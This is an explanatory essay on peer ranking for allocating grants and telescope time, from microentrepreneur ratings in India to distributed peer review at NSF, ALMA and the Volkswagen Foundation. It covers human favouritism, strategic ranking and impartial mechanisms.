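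| Basis for choosing the top third | Return in income, original | Return in income, corrected | Return in profits, original | Return in profits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable traits | 14% | 40% | 29% | 26% |
| Peer ratings | 30% | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Both | 38% | 47% | 35% | 38% |

After the correction, observable traits do somewhat better than peer ratings if a lender can use only one of the two. In 2019, before the correction, the researchers had written in VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* that neighbours identified good investments far more effectively than methods based on business characteristics.

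Peer ratings still add information beyond observable traits. Using both raises the return in profits from 26% to 38%, which is statistically significant, and the return in income from 40% to 47%, which is not.

The comparison may also overstate how well the observable traits predict results. The researchers fitted their prediction to the results of the same owners on whom they tested it, whereas the neighbours gave their ratings before anyone received a grant. The statistical method limits this advantage but may not remove it. In a Nigerian business plan competition that Masetto and Ubfal mention, detailed initial data predicted success poorly, even with machine learning. Most of the Amravati data also came from the owners themselves, who might have answered differently if a grant had depended on their answers.

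### When grants depended on the reports

After rating each other's returns, the owners answered questions about one another's income, profits and assets. For these questions, the researchers told half of the groups that the person they ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets, but not how many. Each owner already had 20 tickets, and the top-ranked owner received only one more per question, which kept the lottery close to fair. The other groups believed that their answers were only for research.

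To measure accuracy, Hussam and colleagues compared the peers' reports with what each owner had said about their own income, profits and assets in an earlier survey, converting both to percentiles. Without stakes, if a peer ranked one owner 10 percentiles higher than another, that owner's survey figure was 1.6 percentiles higher on average. With stakes, the difference was 1.1 percentiles, or 34% less. Averaging the reports of all peers made them more accurate, but stakes still reduced accuracy by 30%.

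The researchers did not test the ratings of returns under these conditions. The sample was only just large enough to show whether neighbours could predict returns at all, so all owners gave those ratings before they heard about the extra tickets. The experiment shows that neighbours can identify owners with high returns, and separately that stakes make reports about income, profits and assets less accurate. Predictions of returns could suffer more, because a false prediction is harder to detect than a false report about somebody's assets.

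The ticket rule was also not impartial, because owners could improve their own chances by pushing a close rival out of first place. The results therefore show what can happen without the protection of an impartial rule.

### Payments and public reporting

The researchers tried two remedies. They paid some groups based on the robust truth serum described earlier, and they had some groups show their answers to one another after each question. Combining these treatments with the stakes gave eight conditions, with about 34 groups in each. The table gives the accuracy of the average report about others, measured as the number of percentiles the actual figure rises for each percentile rise in the ranking.

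| Condition | Without stakes | With stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Private, unpaid | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Private, paid | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Public, unpaid | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Public, paid | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When grants were at stake and reports were private, payments raised accuracy from 0.12 to 0.26. The evidence is suggestive, since the increase has a standard error of 0.08. Combining the public and private groups reduces the gain when grants were at stake to 0.09, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Without stakes, payments made no difference on average.

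Public reporting helped only when nothing depended on the answers. The researchers suggest that an audience puts people under pressure both to favour relatives, who hope for a good ranking, and to be honest, as other neighbours expect.

Most of the drop in accuracy caused by stakes also occurred in the public, unpaid groups, where accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.14. In the private, unpaid groups it fell from 0.15 to 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A funder who collects confidential reports without paying for them therefore learns little from the headline figure of a third.

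Hussam and colleagues did not show the owners the payment formula because they considered it infeasible to explain to people who mostly had little familiarity with numbers. Instead, they told the owners in a video that people who reported their true beliefs would earn 100 rupees more on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. The owners also had to predict how the others would rate each person, by distributing 20 coins among the possible ratings.

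The experiment therefore tests a promise that honesty pays, and Lehmann's objection to the laboratory studies of truth serums applies here too. Two findings from an earlier study by Rigol and Roth in a similar population partly answer it. Owners who received this promise were about as accurate as owners who received a fully explained payment for reports that later proved correct, and both groups did better than unpaid owners. Rigol and Roth also estimated the owners' beliefs and found that honest reports did earn the most. But the owners had little time to learn how the payments worked, and applicants to a permanent programme would have more opportunity to look for ways to exploit the formula.

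The payments were cheap, at about 40 rupees per 6,000-rupee grant for the question about returns. But they did not make owners more accurate about themselves, so they would not make self-assessments safe to use.

### Favouritism and self-interest

The experiment also measured how owners rated their relatives and close friends, using other group members' reports to identify the friendships. In the private, unpaid groups without stakes, owners placed relatives 0.47 points higher than other members on the five-point scale, and close friends 0.34 points higher.

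| Advantage in rating (points) | Relatives, without stakes | Relatives, with stakes | Close friends, without stakes | Close friends, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, unpaid | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Private, paid | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Public, unpaid | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In the private, unpaid groups, the advantage was smaller when a grant was at stake. This conflicts with the usual summary of the experiment, in which owners favoured friends and family especially when the rankings affected the grants. Olckers and Walsh summarise it this way, and the researchers said much the same in VoxDev. The decrease for relatives could be due to chance, but these estimates are not evidence that favouritism caused the loss of accuracy.

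Owners who rate their relatives highly may sincerely think well of them, or the relatives may really be more successful than the other members. But when nothing was at stake, the advantage for relatives almost disappeared if others could see the ratings, which suggests that at least part of the favouritism was deliberate. Masetto and Ubfal found the preference for relatives mainly among men, while women also favoured close friends.

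The loss of accuracy could instead come from owners who marked down their strongest rivals, or from generosity. The extra tickets went to the people whose neighbours ranked them highest for income, profits or assets, and some owners may have tried to direct the tickets to someone poorer. Hussam and colleagues could not separate this motive from the others, so the experiment does not show whether self-interest or favouritism reduced accuracy more.

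Favouritism is clearer in two observational studies that Olckers and Walsh describe. Village chiefs in Malawi were more likely to give food subsidies to relatives, and loan committees in Thailand were more likely to lend to people with social ties to them. However, Alatas and colleagues (2019) found that local elites in Indonesia did not distort aid programmes enough to be a serious concern. Olckers and Walsh add that local selection can be the best option despite some favouritism, because a central office may cost more and have less information.

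### Colleagues competing for promotion

Self-interest is more visible in a Chinese professional services firm. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, analysed 7,778 ratings that 153 employees gave one another between 2010 and 2014. Every employee rated everyone in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be in the top half of colleagues at the same rank and meet objective requirements such as attendance, project experience and length of service.

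The researchers had no independent measure of performance, so they compared ratings from colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for promotion, with ratings from colleagues of other ranks. The table shows estimated differences from the rating a colleague of another rank would give someone who had not met the objective requirements.

| Rater | Requirements not met | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
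| Colleague of another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Colleague of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Colleagues of other ranks gave higher ratings to people who met the requirements, but colleagues of the same rank rated those people 0.33 points lower than people who did not meet them. Huang et al. call this "discriminatory generosity".

Most of the distortion came from generous ratings of unqualified colleagues. Competitors rated them 0.44 points higher than other colleagues did, but rated qualified rivals only 0.06 points lower. Since promotion depended on relative position, high ratings for weak rivals could still push a strong one below the halfway mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that this generosity may also have served to hide the bias against strong rivals.

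Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Praising weaker colleagues could also push the rater into the bottom half, a strange risk for someone who cares only about promotion. Colleagues of the same rank may have been friends, or have seen different aspects of each other's work. The study uses the firm's records, and nobody randomized the stakes.

The bias had little effect on the overall scores, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the average rating from other ranks. The firm could therefore have dropped all ratings between colleagues of the same rank with little change to the scores. This would also have made the ranking impartial, because employees would no longer have rated anyone they were ranked against. The firm would still have had the department head's ratings.

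### What neighbours know about poverty

In community-based targeting, residents meet and rank households from poorest to richest, and the poorest receive aid. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared this method in 640 Indonesian villages with a proxy-means test, which estimates a household's consumption from its assets and other visible characteristics. It also tested a combination of the two methods.

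The community meetings had an error rate about three percentage points higher than the test's in identifying households that consumed less than two dollars per person a day. Residents were nevertheless more satisfied with the meetings' results. Bloch and Olckers explain that communities consider a broader idea of welfare than consumption. The test is therefore better for a principal who defines value by consumption, but one who accepts the community's idea of need may prefer the meetings.

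Alatas and colleagues (2016) later used network data from the same experiment, in which residents ranked eight other households. Residents often said they didn't know which of two households was poorer. They knew less about households that were socially distant from them, so community targeting did better relative to the test in villages with denser social networks.

In *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021), Bloch and Olckers used the Indonesian data to see how their own method might perform. They built a ranking for each community from nine households' separate reports and compared it with the result of the village meeting, judging both against a detailed consumption survey. The two were about equally accurate, so separate reports can replace a meeting with no obvious loss. But the households had not reported under the new method's rules, so the comparison does not show whether those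 rules would keep people honest.

*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) combines community rankings from Indonesia and Burkina Faso with data on household characteristics. Its statistical model gives less weight to unreliable rankers, as a peer value should, and removes the effect of local elite connections from the scores.

Neighbours can agree with one another without knowing what the principal needs to know. Olckers and Walsh describe a study by Trachtman and colleagues in which 300 Indonesian residents largely agreed about who was needy, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances and failed to identify households in immediate need. This would be a serious problem for emergency aid and for payments that reward agreement.

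Neighbours in Amravati seem to have known far more about each other than the 507 residents in the Abidjan study did, possibly because the Amravati groups were made up of near neighbours who all owned businesses and saw each other often. A principal should therefore test how much people in a given place know about each other before relying on their reports.

### Peers who have only recently met

A project in Ghana is testing whether a programme can create this knowledge among people who start out as strangers. In *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) work with a government programme for firms with 6 to 30 employees. Entrepreneurs took four days of classes in groups of 10 to 20. About seven months later, 333 of them attended networking sessions in groups of six and talked to each of the other five for 20 minutes.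 Only 14% of the pairs had known each other before the programme.

The entrepreneurs then ranked the members of their group. Each additional point in the average education ranking was associated with 1.14 more years of schooling, and rankings of firm size and profits also matched the actual figures. A few days of contact were enough for people to learn basic facts about each other.

Such facts would add little to what a principal knows, since an application form could collect most of them. The harder question is whether the entrepreneurs can predict who will benefit most from support. To test this, Awadey and colleagues collected predictions and varied whether resources depended on them. They are also testing two ways to discourage misreporting. As of March 2026, the experiment was still running and its results were unpublished.

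### How a ranking-based mechanism would work in Amravati

None of these studies tests a ranking-based mechanism. The lottery in Amravati resembles one in that it chose winners at random, but it gave extra tickets to the highest-ranked person without checking whether that person's own report had affected the ranking.

Such a mechanism would work poorly in a group of five. Four peers rate each owner, so a single peer can raise a rival's average by a full point by changing a rating from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of these averages across owners is only 0.73 points. A leader could therefore often put a rival first by rating that rival higher, and the principal would frequently have to withhold the grant.

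The same ratings would work much better in a single ranking of all 1,345 owners. With 448 grants, about the number in the experiment, the principal could set the threshold at 448 places and give a grant to every owner who passes the check. Each owner rates only four others, so an owner can fall by at most four places. If their peer values were not negative, the top 444 owners would certainly pass, and at most four grants would go unused. This assumes that ratings from different neighbourhoods are comparable.

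The extension for friends described earlier would also keep owners from helping relatives in their group. It would still put at most four grants at risk, because members of a group all rate the same people. Losing ratings would be a bigger drawback, since each owner has only about four and accuracy improved with every additional one.

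## Peer ranking in use: telescope time and research grants

Distributed peer review began with one astronomer's workload. Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 telescope applications for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). He and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed that the applicants do this work themselves. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, describe the scheme in five steps:

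1. Each applicant receives a few rival proposals from the same subfield.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order in which the community would rank them, not by personal preference.
3. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own place in the competition.
4. The organisers merge the rankings. With m proposals per applicant, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points and the last gets 0.
5. Applicants whose rankings match the merged order move up a few places, and those furthest from it move down.

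Merrifield and Saari simulated 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the merged ranking were about as large as this uncertainty. They then had 10% of applicants rank at random and 5% reverse their rankings. Comparing each ranking with the merged one separated these groups well enough for the organisers to discard the worst rankings, although a complete reversal is the easiest lie to detect.

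### How the bonus works

The US National Science Foundation tried the scheme in 2013 in one engineering programme, Sensors and Sensing Systems. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules. Groups contained 25 to 40 proposals, and each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven of them. A proposal's score was the total points it received from its seven reviewers divided by 42, the maximum possible.

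To set the bonus, NSF compared each applicant's ranking with the merged order of the same seven proposals. Let Q be the total number of places by which the two differ. It is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for an exact reversal. If a is the average gap between neighbouring scores in the group, the applicant's own proposal gains

$$B = 2a \times \frac{24 - Q}{24}.$$

A perfect match is therefore worth about two places. In NSF's example, an applicant with Q = 18 receives a quarter of the maximum.

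Suppose 25 proposals have scores from 0 to 1, so a is 0.04 and the full bonus is 0.08. R, A and B compete for the last grant, with scores of 0.83, 0.81 and 0.74 before bonuses. A reviews R and six proposals that have no chance of funding. Everyone else gets the full bonus, and the merged order of the seven proposals A reviews stays the same whatever A submits.

| A's ranking | A's bonus | A's total | R's total | B's total | Winner |
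|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with R first | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.82 | R |
| Completely reversed | 0 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 | B |
| Honest, except that R is last | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 | A |

The bonus deters A from reversing the whole ranking, because A would lose all of the bonus and fall behind B. It does not deter A from moving only R to last place, because A then loses half the bonus, or 0.04, while R loses six points out of 42, or 0.14.

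The scheme is not impartial, because A's ranking affects whether A wins, both through A's bonus and through R's score. A proper peer-prediction payment would make it best for reviewers to report their own impressions, but this bonus can penalize them for doing so. A reviewer who thinks a speculative proposal is the best of the seven but expects the merged order to put it last would lose half the bonus by ranking it first. Aziz and colleagues compare the scheme to Keynes's "Beauty Contest", in which judges win by guessing what the other judges will choose. They add that removing the bonus may be worse, because nothing would then discourage applicants from marking down their rivals.

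The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected to the idea on principle. He asked on the blog My Biased Coin (2013) why skill at reviewing should help decide who gets research money.

### Collusion and safe proposals

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the NSF rules for a group of 25 proposals with funding for the top 15%. Without a bonus, an applicant close to the funding line could raise their chance of a grant by up to 30% by reversing their ranking. With the bonus, reversing the ranking lowered that chance by about 8%. The bonus also shifted the chances of honest applicants by about 4%. An applicant can rank seven proposals perfectly and still fail to match the merged order, because that order depends partly on which proposals other reviewers received. Naghizadeh and Liu considered this acceptable, though they had not ruled out subtler lies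 like the one in the table.

The bonus did little to discourage collusion. In one simulation, the applicant with the eighth-best proposal reviewed an ally's, which was sixth-best, ranked it first and reversed the order of the other six. This raised the ally's chance of funding by close to 30% and lowered the reviewer's own by about 0.3%. In a group of 25, an applicant has a 7/24 chance, or 29%, of reviewing any given other applicant's proposal. Applicants also saw the names of everyone in their group when they declared conflicts of interest, so they knew whom to approach. Someone could submit a weak proposal just for the chance to review a friend's.

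As remedies, Naghizadeh and Liu suggest never letting two applicants review each other and having a panel check the leading proposals. The first prevents an immediate exchange of favours, but one applicant can still favour another. NSF had a safeguard similar to the second, because its programme director made the final decisions and used the ranking only as advice.

Merrifield and Saari feared a drift towards safe projects, so they suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative work. Applicants who supported such work would then also match the consensus. This works only if applicants expect the others to follow the instruction.

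Even honest reviewers can put a controversial proposal at a disadvantage. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a proposal that half the reviewers ranked about five places too high and half about five places too low. Its chance of funding fell if it was really third-best, because favourable reviewers could hardly rank it any higher, while the others could still rank it much lower. The chance rose if the proposal was really ninth-best. Averaging the ranks causes this, so abolishing the bonus would not solve the problem.

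These predictions remain largely untested because NSF has not published its results. *A radical change in peer review*, a news summary from *Science* reposted by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, reports that the reviews seemed comparable in quality to the usual ones and that the pilot saved time and money, but these findings are not evidence about collusion or caution.

### Telescopes that rely on applicants

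The Gemini Observatory tested distributed review in 2014 on Canadian proposals that its regular committee was also grading. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that the two sets of results were somewhat correlated and agreed about the weakest proposals. But participation was voluntary, and the applicants whose proposals the committee ranked highest did not take part. Some applicants declined because ten reviews seemed too many, or because they expected to get telescope time anyway. The trial therefore could not show whether applicants would recognise the best proposals.

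ESO was slower to adopt the method. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues studied it there in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). Physics Today called the results promising but noted that ESO had not committed to using the method. ESO has since introduced it for smaller programmes.

The largest test is at ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) describes ALMA's first full round, in 2021, as the first time an observatory awarded most of its time through review by applicants. Since 2022 ALMA has used this method for all proposals except those for its largest programmes, which make up about 2% of the total. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares eight rounds of panel review with five rounds of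 review by applicants.

| | Panels, 2019 | Applicants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,759 | 1,595 |
| Reviewers | 158 | 1,106 |
| Reviews | 10,702 | 15,931 |

At ALMA, each proposal team names one member, who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst without seeing the authors' names. In a second stage, reviewers can read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they change only 6.5% of the ranks. ALMA rejects a team's proposal if its reviewer does not finish the first stage. The rules include no bonus for matching the consensus.

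To compare the two systems, Carpenter and Corvillón converted the panellists' old scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals. They also measured how often two reviewers put the same two proposals in the same order, which would happen half the time if both ranked at random.

| | Applicants | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of the ranks a proposal receives (places) | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
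| Chance that two reviewers order two proposals the same way | 0.56–0.57 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.63–0.71 |

Applicants thus disagree about as much as panellists did before discussing the proposals. About 26% of proposals receive the best possible rank from one applicant and the worst from another. Discussion reduced disagreement among panellists, but some of the reduction may have come from group pressure rather than better judgement.

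The similarity makes widespread sabotage unlikely, since reviewers who distorted their rankings to hurt rivals would agree less often. But a small amount of sabotage would be hard to detect this way. If one applicant in twenty reversed their whole ranking, the chance of agreement would fall only from about 0.565 to 0.553. Moving a single strong rival to the bottom would have an even smaller effect. Carpenter and Corvillón did not test for strategic ranking directly, for instance by checking whether applicants rank their closest competitors lower than other reviewers do. Anonymity may make strategic ranking harder, although specialists can sometimes guess who wrote a proposal.

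Applicants also chose about as wide a range of topics as panels did. In both systems, the top 15% of proposals covered 87% of the scientific keywords that applicants had used. This is only weak evidence against a bias towards safe work, because a cautious project and a daring one can share a keyword. ALMA also has no consensus bonus, the feature of the NSF scheme that worried its critics most.

Careless reviewing is easier to see. In 2025, reviewers judged a random sample of one another's comments without knowing the ranks or who wrote the comments. They rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality, with no clear difference between students and senior researchers. At that rate, a team that receives ten reviews has a 65% chance of getting at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón suspect that compulsory reviewing contributes to the low-quality reviews. ALMA's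 penalty makes people finish their reviews but gives them little reason to do them well.

ALMA provides evidence with a scale and stakes that laboratory experiments lack. Applicants have reviewed more than 8,000 proposals, and only about one in seven succeeded. But ALMA introduced full anonymity at the same time as distributed review, so the data cannot separate their effects. No one knows what discoveries the rejected proposals would have led to, and Carpenter and Corvillón did not track the results of the approved ones. Even if applicants and panels agree, they could share the same blind spots.

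### Research funders

The Volkswagen Foundation's trial is more informative about individual decisions, because a panel and the applicants judged the same proposals. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, 323 applicants from 140 project teams each scored four or five proposals. The applicants chose ten projects and the panel chose eleven, with three in common. Two random selections of this size would share fewer than one project on average, so the panel and the applicants agreed only a little more than chance would explain. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* adds that eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage.

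The applicants' own selection was also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners kept their grants. Differences between reviewers explained 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals explained only 9%, so much of the outcome depended on who reviewed a proposal. Both applicants and panellists gave originality more weight than any other criterion. This is some evidence against a preference for safe work, at least in a call that asked for new ideas and had no consensus bonus.

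The disagreement with the panel does not show that applicants chose worse projects, because the panel's choices are not necessarily the best ones either. Panels can be just as inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

Funders have clearer evidence about workload. RoRI reports that the time each person spent reviewing fell by about 60%, or by 87% if the panel meeting is included, while the total attention each proposal received at least tripled. Among applicants, 83% of those funded and 60% of those rejected were willing to go through the process again. Submissions rose by 18% between the foundation's first and second trials.

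The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a trial of the method in 2016 but had not extended the trial when Physics Today reported on the method. The Dutch Research Council has also experimented with it. UK Research and Innovation found in a trial that the method more than halved review time, and plans to use it more widely.

### Reviewing a flood of submissions in stages

Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled between 2021 and 2026, to 30,709. A 2026 proposal, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, would use authors' rankings to decide which papers deserve a full review. For every 1,000 papers, it works as follows:

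1. An AI system checks each paper for clarity and basic errors, and turns back 200.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, which the authors correct and approve.
3. One author per submission sorts sets of ten summaries from best to worst, and 20 different authors rank each paper.
4. The 300 leading papers each receive three full reviews, and the conference accepts 245.

In simulations, this cuts expert time per submission from today's 6 hours to 3.4, and raises the acceptance rate for papers that truly rank between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 95.5%. Limits on who may submit save much less time. A rule that the conference ICLR adopted for new authors would save only about 4% of the hours.

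The simulations rest on untested assumptions. They assume that the AI's verdict and an author's reading of a summary are no less reliable than a full review, although a summary leaves out most of the evidence. They also define quality as what readers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice that all readers share would count as quality. Authors whose papers miss the final stage would also lose out, because they would receive no written review.

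### Lotteries among good proposals

If about half the winners would change with a new set of reviewers, chance already plays a large part in who gets funded. A funder could make this explicit by drawing some winners at random from the better proposals. IFP's *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants* proposes a draw among good proposals that narrowly missed funding under ordinary review. It argues that this would get some value from work reviewers have already done, and could support more unusual ideas and a wider range of researchers. Participants in trials in New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland mostly approved of such lotteries.

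The ALMA data support limiting the lottery to the middle of the ranking. Reviewers' ranks typically differ by about 2.8 places for middling proposals, but by only 2.1 for the best and 1.9 for the worst. A lottery that included the clear leaders would discard information that reviewers seem to have.

Lotteries also reduce the reward for sabotage. Suppose a funder has ten grants. If the top ten proposals win, the applicant in eleventh place can win a grant by pushing one rival down. If the funder draws ten winners from the top 30, the applicant in 31st place gains only a one-in-three chance by doing the same, and applicants in the top 30 gain nothing. If the funder funds the leaders outright and draws lots for the remaining grants, there are two thresholds at which an applicant can benefit from a lie.

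### Does anyone check an applicant's own influence?

A lottery alone does not make a ranking impartial, because an applicant near the threshold can still push a rival out of the draw. A ranking-based mechanism prevents this by checking the drawn applicant's robust rank, which is the worst place that any report they made could give them. The published rules for the systems described here do not include this check. The systems also do not use partition or credible subset rules, which would protect against self-interested reports too. They rely instead on anonymity, disqualifying people who do not finish their reviews, discarding extreme scores or a final decision by staff.

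The loss from adding the check would depend on the size of the competition. The number of places that could fail it is at most the number of rivals that one applicant reviews. The table is based on an assumed 15% success rate for proposals at NSF and ALMA.

| Competition | Places that win | Rivals that one applicant or team reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, group of 25 | about 4 | 7 |
| Volkswagen Foundation, 140 proposals | 10 | about 10 |
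| ALMA, one of five equal science categories | about 48 | 10 |
| ALMA, all proposals in one list | about 240 | 10 |

In the two smaller competitions, the check could leave the funder with no awards it was sure to make. ALMA would have to withhold at most about 4% of places if it ranked all proposals in one list, or about a fifth if it ranked each category separately. Some ALMA applicants submit several proposals and review ten for each, so they could affect more places. NSF would also have had to drop its consensus bonus, which is not impartial.
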